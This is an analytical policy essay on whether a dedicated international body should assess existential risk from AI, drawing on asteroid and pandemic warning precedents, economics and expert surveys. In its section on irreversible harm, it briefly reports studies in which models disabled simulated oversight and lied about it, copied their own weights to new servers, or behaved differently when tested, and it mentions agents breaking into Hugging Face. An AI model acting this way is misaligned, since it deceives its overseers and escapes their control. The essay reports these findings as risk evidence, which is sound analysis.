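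The two groups agreed on thresholds long before they needed them. The network issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The planning group starts work on possible missions when the asteroid is larger than 50 metres, the chance is above 1 percent and the impact would be within 50 years.

Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts much better than anyone can estimate that of nuclear war. They rate asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 (no real danger) to 10 (a certain collision that would devastate the planet). Two or three new asteroids a year reach level 1, and later observations usually return them to 0. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that only two asteroids have reached level 3 or higher in the past 25 years, the second being 2024 YR4. For this review,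 Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, interviewed 36 specialists and read about 900 emails.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile picked up an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to flatten buildings up to 50 kilometres from the impact but far too small to threaten humanity. Three centres, at NASA, at ESA and in Italy, calculated the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

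| Date | Estimated chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% at first | The asteroid reaches level 1 on the Torino scale |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA's centre finds that the estimate is still not falling |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first warning outside an exercise |
| 30 January | | The UN space office informs governments |
| 5 February | Above 1% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend a mission |
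| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaks. ESA's is 2.8% and the Italian centre's 2.3% |
| 20 or 21 February | Below 1% | New observations shift the likely orbits away from Earth |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

(Borzych dates the fall below 1 percent to 20 February and the network to the 21st.)

The estimate rose because the astronomers were learning more, though a reader of the headlines could have thought they kept changing their minds. If the first observations leave 1,000 equally plausible paths, 10 of which hit Earth, the chance of impact is 1 percent. If better observations then rule out 700 of the paths that miss, the same 10 are now among only 300, and the chance rises to 3.3 percent. If a later observation rules out all 10, the chance falls to zero.

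In its January warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), IAWN told governments that the estimated probability of impact could climb to a few tens of percent by April, but would more likely drop back below 1 percent. It also gave the date after which the asteroid would be too faint to observe until June 2028. Governments therefore knew when to expect new information, which assessors of AI can rarely tell them.

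The planning group had good reason to wait. The asteroid seemed to meet all three of the group's criteria, but those are only guidance, and members expected better observations until April or May. If the estimate had stayed near 3 percent as the asteroid faded, governments would have faced a harder choice, because they would have had to decide whether to pay for a spacecraft without any new observations for three years. NASA specialists later looked at a mission that would leave in December 2025 and reach the asteroid in February 2027. Their leader told Borzych that nobody could prepare one that fast with today's technology.

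The assessments depended mostly on open data. At least 63 observatories and other instruments supplied more than 500 measurements to a public clearing house, some of them from amateurs. The three centres checked which data the others were using but kept their own methods. Their estimates could differ considerably (0.5, 0.89 and 0.99 percent at one point in January), but anyone with the right training could see why. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) reported the same 0.004 percent from all three.

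The review also found weaknesses. Radar would probably have settled the matter within days, but the observing window for the only suitable instrument still working closed around 29 December, before the specialists knew that the asteroid deserved their attention. Scientists who study asteroid composition didn't follow the automatic risk list either. When wildfires closed NASA's centre in California, much of the orbit work depended on one specialist, Davide Farnocchia, who carried on from his home in Idaho. The false alarm may have prepared the network better than an exercise would have, and when another asteroid briefly reached level 1 in April 2025, the network tried out an automatic alert.

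Borzych's review is NASA's account of its own work, so its favourable verdict is unsurprising. Astronomers would certainly have tracked 2024 YR4 without any UN endorsement, and they set up an informal chat channel on 17 January without waiting for the formal process. The official groups added a warning with agreed figures, at a threshold nobody had to negotiate under pressure, and a place where space agencies could decide together not to act yet. A 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon remained, and astronomers ruled that out too with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

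### The pandemic warning of 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) was set up in 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa (GPMB's *Global health security hangs in the balance* (2025)). The heads of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank convene it, and its members include political leaders and specialists in health, economics and law. The GPMB describes itself as an "independent monitoring and accountability body", so it is closer to an auditor without powers than to a scientific panel.

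The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*, in September 2019. It warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The board asked governments to spend more on preparedness and set milestones for September 2020. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic had led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

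Governments did very little with the warning in those three months, though none could have built laboratories, stockpiles and hospital capacity in that time. More damagingly, the 2019 report found that governments had carried out many recommendations from earlier reviews badly or not at all. It described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which money arrives with an outbreak and disappears after it. In September 2020 the board concluded that leaders had invested too little in preparedness and that everyone was suffering as a result.

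Governments did not prepare adequately for Covid-19, even though influenza pandemics had occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 and epidemiologists understood well how a respiratory virus spreads. Epidemiologists could not predict the date or the virus, but they had far better evidence of how often pandemics occur and how they develop than anyone has for an AI catastrophe. Supporters of a dedicated body on AI sometimes seem to assume that a clear enough scientific warning would lead to action, and the failure to prepare for Covid-19 should make them less confident.

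The asteroid warning was easier to act on because, for the first few weeks, governments had to provide almost nothing except telescope time. The pandemic board was asking finance ministries to spend money every year preparing for an event whose date was unknown. Acting on a warning about AI could be more expensive still if it meant delaying products in which companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

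After COVID-19, governments set up a fund for preparedness and, in May 2025, adopted a WHO agreement on pandemics. The board probably deserves little credit for either, since the pandemic itself gave governments a much stronger reason to act.

The board also depended on information that governments controlled. Governments decide how quickly to report an outbreak, and they largely assess their own readiness. The Independent Panel began by reviewing the response to COVID-19 at the WHO's request. Its survey *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) describes the present monitoring system as "fragmented, underfunded, largely self-reported or voluntary, and not sufficiently independent". Much the same is true of AI, except that companies control the information.

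A body devoted to one danger can close even when its own members think the danger is growing. In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) announced that it would end its mandate that year (GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*). *A World on the Edge* (2026), its report for the year, says that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, and calls for independent monitoring of pandemic risk.

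### Comparison with AI

The asteroid groups are the most attractive template for an AI body, but much of their success comes from the nature of asteroids. An asteroid's path doesn't change when astronomers publish its orbit. Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and companies can change their models or stop sharing results after an unwelcome finding. More observation therefore won't necessarily reduce the uncertainty about AI.

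A body on AI also could not simply copy the 1 percent threshold. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of two, the way the three centres did for 2024 YR4. One percent would also be far too high for the worst outcomes. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and most governments would want to hear about the risk sooner. A workable threshold would have to be based on something observable, such as an AI system disabling its own monitoring outside a test.

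| Feature | Precedent | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing consequences without estimating how likely the event is | Nuclear panel | Yes for specific failures, less well for gradual ones |
| Power to commission new studies | Nuclear panel | Yes, but governments would probably have to extend the UN Panel's mandate |
| Creation by majority vote over the objections of major powers | Nuclear panel | Legally yes, but it could cost the body access to data from the United States |
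| A single report with no plan to update it | Nuclear study of 1988 and, so far, the present panel | No, because AI changes too fast |
| Warning thresholds agreed in advance | Asteroid groups | Yes for incidents and test results, no for probabilities |
| Several teams that check one another's results | Asteroid groups | Only if companies give more than one team access to the same models |
| Separate groups for assessing the danger and planning the response | Asteroid groups | Yes, though a group to plan the response would also have to be created |
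| Open data | Asteroid groups | No, because companies hold much of the evidence |
| A known frequency | Asteroids, and to a lesser extent pandemics | No |
| Uncertainty that shrinks on a predictable schedule | Asteroids | No |
| Regular checks on whether governments are prepared | Pandemic board | Yes, if the body can verify what governments and companies report |
| Influence through public warnings alone | Pandemic board | Yes, but it achieved little before COVID-19 |

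## The argument for a dedicated body

Governments have set up institutions for single dangers before, but that doesn't show that AI needs one. A complete argument for a dedicated body has five premises:

1. Nobody can rule out irreversible global harm from advanced AI.
2. Evidence good enough for a consensus may come too late.
3. Broad panels tend to neglect such outcomes.
4. A dedicated body would correct this better than a chapter or a brief.
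5. The gain is worth the cost.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone could believe that AI might end humanity and still oppose the body because they think a chapter in an existing report would be enough. A reader who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats the premises as independent, should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true.

### Nobody can rule out irreversible harm

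The premise that nobody can rule out an existential catastrophe from AI carries little weight on its own, because the same is true of an alien invasion. It starts to matter when someone can describe how the harm would happen and researchers have observed parts of that process.

The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) examines three conditions for loss of control: the necessary abilities, a harmful tendency and permissive surroundings. Bengio later saw all three combined in the Hugging Face break-in.

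The evidence on abilities is mixed. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, researchers gave a model access to files presented as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, which an AI system would probably need to pass to keep spreading.

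An experiment with a simple game shows how a harmful tendency can arise by accident. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, the researchers could not have told whether the agent was learning to fetch the coin or to go to that location, because both looked the same.

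People decide where an AI system operates and what it can do there, for instance by letting it run code, spend money or work on a power grid. Bengio and colleagues expect that competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards such as limits on access.

They concluded that AI systems could not yet combine the relevant abilities over long periods in the real world. They used evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the agents that broke into Hugging Face the following summer. That incident makes the premise more plausible, but the case for *irreversible* harm still depends on reasoning about more capable systems. This reasoning is enough to conclude that nobody can rule out such harm, but it doesn't support any particular probability. Estimates of the chance of extinction vary enormously.

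### Evidence may come too late

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it might be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues also stress that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures.

Existential risk is the extreme case. Epidemiologists can study one outbreak and prepare for the next, but nobody could learn from an extinction. A consensus would have to come from indirect signs such as test results and smaller incidents. The time between the first clear signs and a disaster would depend heavily on how quickly AI improves, and forecasts of that differ widely. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios that the OECD developed for 2030:

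| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | They are useful assistants that can work on a computer but struggle to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
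| Progress continues | They complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with only general directions | Five decades of steady growth in computing power |
| Progress accelerates | They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible. Even people who expect progress to continue can disagree widely about its pace. At the time of Bengio and colleagues' report, AI systems could complete software tasks that take an expert about 30 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate, and the length of these tasks had doubled roughly every seven months. The United Nations report gives a doubling time of four to seven months but no success rate. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, a seven-month doubling time leads to tasks of about 58 hours by the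 end of 2029, or a week and a half of full-time work. A four-month doubling time leads to about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

These calculations extrapolate a trend that could stop at any time. The test tasks also leave out many difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information. A failure rate of one in five would be too high for most professional uses.

Forecasters were divided too. A pilot study asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, generalists with unusual skill at prediction. At least one cautious forecast has already failed. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts saw a 50 percent chance that AI would solve 75 percent of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030.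 The United Nations report gives a top score of 88 percent on FrontierMath in 2026. (The two figures may not refer to exactly the same problems, and progress in mathematics has been unusually fast.)

If AI progress stalls or slows, annual reports can probably keep up. If it accelerates, they probably can't, but a new body could come too late as well. If the UN General Assembly added one to the Panel's mandate at the session that opens in September 2027, and its first report took a year, governments would read that report in late 2028 at the earliest. The possibility of rapid progress is therefore a reason to prefer a small working group that the Panel's members could set up themselves.

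Governments can also act too late because they demand too much evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that very high standards of proof lead policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. They point to debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation and protect companies. Tobacco is an imperfect parallel to loss of control over AI. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but much of the evidence about loss of control is missing.

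Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help them identify and study the risks of AI, and list 15 goals for such rules. A panel without legal powers can only assess evidence that others produce, so it could not replace these rules.

The amount of evidence that governments need also depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti's view with that of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would clearly persuade them. Miotti and Wasil think that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Under that requirement, a lack of evidence would delay the developer rather than the regulator, which would largely remove the risk of acting too late but increase the risk of blocking something harmless.

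### Broad panels tend to neglect the worst outcomes

The UN Panel's first report contained little about extreme outcomes, and the IPCC did not give them their own chapter until its seventh assessment. "Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?" also suggests that scientists tend to understate alarming results. One objection to applying this argument to AI is that other experts are already studying extreme outcomes.

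The UN Panel has published its brief on loss of control, and the International AI Safety Report covers the subject in eight of its roughly fifty pages on risks, so it is hardly neglected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also has a section on assessing the risk. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the 2026 Safety Report, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. A new unit on loss of control would compete with the Safety Report for authors and readers.

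Duplication can be useful if it provides an independent check, as it did when three centres calculated the path of the same asteroid. But the two AI assessments share Bengio, as well as Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN Panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. A third group that read the same papers and recruited from the same circle would not be much of an independent check.

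The objection is much weaker for the rest of existential risk. The Safety Report's section on loss of control covers only the *active* kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. Its section on human autonomy only partly covers the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* has a section on whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Even on active loss of control, the Safety Report notes a lack of detailed threat models, which set out step by step how a disaster could happen. It also reports that it is difficult to tell when AI models would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards. A dedicated body could work on these gaps without repeating either assessment.

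Broad reports can still draw public attention to extreme risks. The Panel's July report barely mentioned catastrophe, but The Straits Times ran a Reuters story on the report under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Readers learned that the Panel was worried about a catastrophe, but they could not have learned from the report how one would unfold.

### Would a separate body do better than a chapter or a brief?

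The strongest evidence from climate science is the IPCC's experience with sea level, which supports adding a chapter. The UN Panel could likewise add a chapter on existential risk to its annual report, making one group of authors responsible for the subject. This would be cheaper and simpler than creating a new body.

The case for a separate body therefore depends on work that has to continue between reports. Someone has to update the threat models when a more capable system appears, keep asking companies for test results, and be ready to write within days of an incident. The people who wrote a chapter or a brief have usually returned to their other jobs by then.

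Separation could also isolate the subject. If the UN Panel gave all work on extinction and permanent loss of control to a group of six members, the economists on the Panel might stop asking what political power people would have without wages, because that would be the group's job. Finance ministries would read the chapter on the economy and skip the group's chapter. If the group attracted the members who were already most worried about these risks, its findings would also be easier to dismiss.

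Governments have had similar trouble with offices for women's affairs. At the 1995 UN conference in Beijing, they acknowledged that these offices were often marginal, with unclear mandates and too few staff. They committed to considering women's interests in all areas of policy, an approach called gender mainstreaming. But when everyone is responsible for a subject, it can easily end up with nobody in charge. In 2010 the UN General Assembly merged four small units into a larger one, UN Women, which promotes women's interests throughout the UN and runs its own programmes. The parallel is loose, but it suggests that a specialised body works best when its staff also have a role in other people's work.

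The UN Panel could arrange this fairly easily. One member of the existential risk group could also help write the chapter on the economy, and another the chapter on human rights. If the economists described a future in which wages collapse, the group would examine whether people could recover their political influence, and would report its answer in both its own chapter and the economists' chapter. Without such links, a chapter on existential risk would probably be better than a dedicated body.

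### Fat tails and the cost of being wrong

The usual economic argument for spending money on improbable disasters concerns "fat tails". A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more severe. As an invented example, suppose that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times less likely:

| Deaths | Chance this century | Expected deaths |
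|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.008% | 80,000 |

The rarest disaster in the table accounts for more than half of the expected deaths, so an assessment that left it out as too improbable would miss most of them.

The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In the standard model he used, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If consumption falls to a hundredth of its present level, an extra unit might be worth 10,000 times as much. The value of saving one unit for the future is the average of what it would be worth in each possible future, weighted by probability.

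This average is finite if the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread. But researchers have to estimate the spread from limited data, and that additional uncertainty produces a fat tail. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. Weitzman concluded that cost-benefit analyses of climate change can depend almost entirely on how they treat the worst outcomes, about which researchers know very little. He did not recommend that society give up almost everything it has now to protect the future, although the result implies this if read literally.

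William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is very fat, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn about the danger and respond in time. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the infinity disappears if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, however high. A thin-tailed risk can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

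Weitzman's argument also applies to asteroids, engineered pathogens and nuclear war, and a society can't spend almost everything it has on each of them. Ian Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that whether to prevent one catastrophe depends on which others society faces, so it can be right to prevent only some of them even when each would be worth preventing on its own.

The critics are right that a fat tail does not by itself show how much to spend on AI. But Nordhaus's condition about learning gives some support to a dedicated body, since its main purpose would be to help governments learn in time. Its success would depend as much on governments as on science.

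### What would the information be worth?

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the governments' response. In it, governments are considering a precaution against AI systems escaping human control, such as much stricter security at every large AI company. The precaution costs $100 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 2 percent chance of happening and would cost $4 trillion.

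If a disaster were on the way in 20 of 1,000 possible futures, taking the precaution in all 1,000 would cost $100 trillion in total and prevent $80 trillion of damage. Governments that go by expected costs would therefore not take it.

In this example, a dedicated body costs $50 million, warns governments in 12 of the 20 dangerous futures, and raises a false alarm in 49 of the 980 safe ones. If governments took the precaution after all 61 warnings, they would spend $6.1 trillion and prevent $48 trillion of damage. The net gain would be $41.9 trillion over 1,000 futures, or an average of $41.9 billion per future. But governments often ignore warnings, and they might have heard the same one from another source. If the body changes what they do after only one warning in ten, the average gain is about $4.2 billion, still more than 80 times the body's cost.

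| Change to the example | Average gain, before the body's cost |
|---|---|
| None | $4.2 billion |
| False alarms are twice as common | $3.7 billion |
| The body detects half as many disasters | $1.9 billion |
| The disaster costs half as much | $1.8 billion |
| The body changes governments' response to one warning in 100 | $0.4 billion |
| Only 2 futures in 1,000 are dangerous | Nothing: too many warnings are false to justify the precaution |
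| The disaster costs 250 times as much | Nothing: the precaution is worthwhile with or without a warning |
| The body never changes what governments do | Nothing |

The body costs so little that it would cover its cost by improving governments' response to about one warning in 840. This result depends on the assumption that it improves any responses at all. In the last three rows, no decision improves, so there is no gain. Governments largely ignored the pandemic board's warning in 2019, so a share close to zero is plausible.

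A bigger disaster doesn't necessarily make the body more valuable. If the damage is large enough, governments should take the precaution straight away, and no report would change that. Supporters could reply that real governments would do nothing, and that the body might persuade them to act, which in the example would be worth a great deal. But the body would then exist more to persuade governments than to inform them, which would be awkward for a panel that is not allowed to recommend policies.

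### The precautionary principle

Another argument for the body relies on the precautionary principle and does not require calculating expected gains. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures to prevent a threatened harm that is serious or irreversible. Governments adopted a version of it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, but limited it to cost-effective measures.

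Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the principle to human extinction from AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about the danger. (Druzin also signed a public statement of concern about the risks of AI.)

As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had become part of general international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend in that direction. It would therefore be premature to tell governments that they have a legal duty to prevent extinction by AI. Even if they had one, it would be a duty to regulate, and setting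 up a scientific body would not fulfil it. But they would still need evidence to choose suitable rules.

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, halting the development of advanced AI might prevent a loss of control, but it could also delay a treatment for a deadly disease. Halting and continuing both carry some risk of serious and irreversible harm, so the strong version would rule out both.

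The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). His rule calls for avoiding the worst possible outcome only when the dangers are realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, some of the other options lead to unacceptable results, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option provides. This rule no longer forbids everything, but it may not support a halt to AI, because people care a great deal about new medicines. It better supports a dedicated body, since governments that fund an assessment give up very little and can still choose any policy afterwards.

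Even an assessment carries some risk. A detailed account of how an AI system could escape human control might help someone build one that does, and a government that reads how powerful AI could become might decide to develop it faster. The body could leave the most dangerous technical details out of its reports, but it would probably still have to describe how powerful AI could become in order to warn governments about it.

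## The objection that existential risk is too speculative to assess

Critics of a dedicated body can accept that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe and still say that scientists have nothing to assess. They make three separate charges:

- Nobody can derive a probability of extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted model.
- Nobody can test the scenarios before they happen.
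- A panel's answer would depend on which experts it asked.

The objection is largely correct about probabilities. That is a good reason for a panel not to publish a probability of extinction, but a much weaker reason to avoid the subject.

### Where a probability could come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

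One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Car insurers do this. Their estimates might change by 20 percent if they compared a driver with a different group, but they can tolerate that. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. We cannot tell from any of these whether anybody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

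A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has an accepted model of either.

That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can defend only by pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a track record is little help with rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the accurate forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better.

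The number of questions needed depends on assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions and that only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1 percent. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, roughly a thousand would probably be enough. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about events that resemble human extinction, so the conclusion still holds.

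Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people often go into AI research believing that AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. This is reasonable for a proposal to ban the open release of AI models, but less so for a proposal to study the question. They do not oppose such study. They accept forecasting as an academic activity and want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

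One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

Their longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains the view of AI behind their scepticism. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as auditing, monitoring and good security. They call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative because nobody knows whether it is greater than zero, but they think research could reduce that uncertainty and want governments to make this a policy goal. A body that collected evidence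 about loss of control would serve that goal, even if its findings were reassuring.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The group ran its latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. About 10 percent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

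The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. It probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a few switching from 5 to 10 can be enough to move the median. The mean rose only to 18.3 percent, from the 16.2 percent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports for 2023.

The question also has no deadline and combines two outcomes, human extinction and permanent disempowerment. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably but powerlessly under AI systems forever could answer 50 percent without expecting AI to kill anyone.

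The response rate is so low that the people who did not reply could change the result completely. In the latest survey, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The true share among everyone invited would be about 5 percent if all those who did not reply thought the probability was lower, and about 95 percent if they all thought it was at least 10 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but some people have a reason not to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined an earlier invitation because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI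 Impacts draws its sample.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* says, in response to criticism of the question's wording, that respondents are randomly assigned different versions and that all three versions had a median of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. The result therefore does not depend on one phrase. This reply would not satisfy Dietterich, since every version still asks about extinction.

The wording can matter in other ways. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI in general, but 10 percent for the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because a failure of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the discrepancy. Still, it is a reason not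 to read much into a difference between 5 and 10 percent.

All these answers also predate the incidents of 2026. In December 2024, 34 percent of respondents wanted AI to develop faster over the following five years, and the same share wanted it to develop more slowly. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The samples and questions differ, so this does not prove that opinion has shifted, but the older figures may no longer describe what researchers think.

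### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a better-designed exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other dangers (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). They gave probabilities, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

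The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less.

In the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The institute traced much of their disagreement to general differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

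Short-term accuracy does not show who is right either. *Assessing near-term accuracy*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

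The shared underestimate is still informative. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled, to over 1.5 percent. If AI is arriving sooner than they expected, they should probably raise their original estimate toward that figure. But most of the gap between them and the most worried experts would remain.

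The organisers had anticipated these limits. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback comes slowly and there are few good substitutes for the long-run outcome.

### How much depends on who answers

The medians vary enormously between groups:

| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
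|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject | Nearly the same, with the addition of "unimpeded" | About 50% |
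| 241 AI language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of its answer. But even a small sample of specialists can disagree widely. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others considered it low, and some said that too little is known to give a number.

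The language models agree much more closely than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 percent of their estimates lie between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But a panel should not count these estimates as 241 independent opinions, because developers trained the models on overlapping text, probably including the surveys of AI researchers.

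Estimates from famous individuals are even harder to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) compares two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the two figures would not give the probability of any defined event. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

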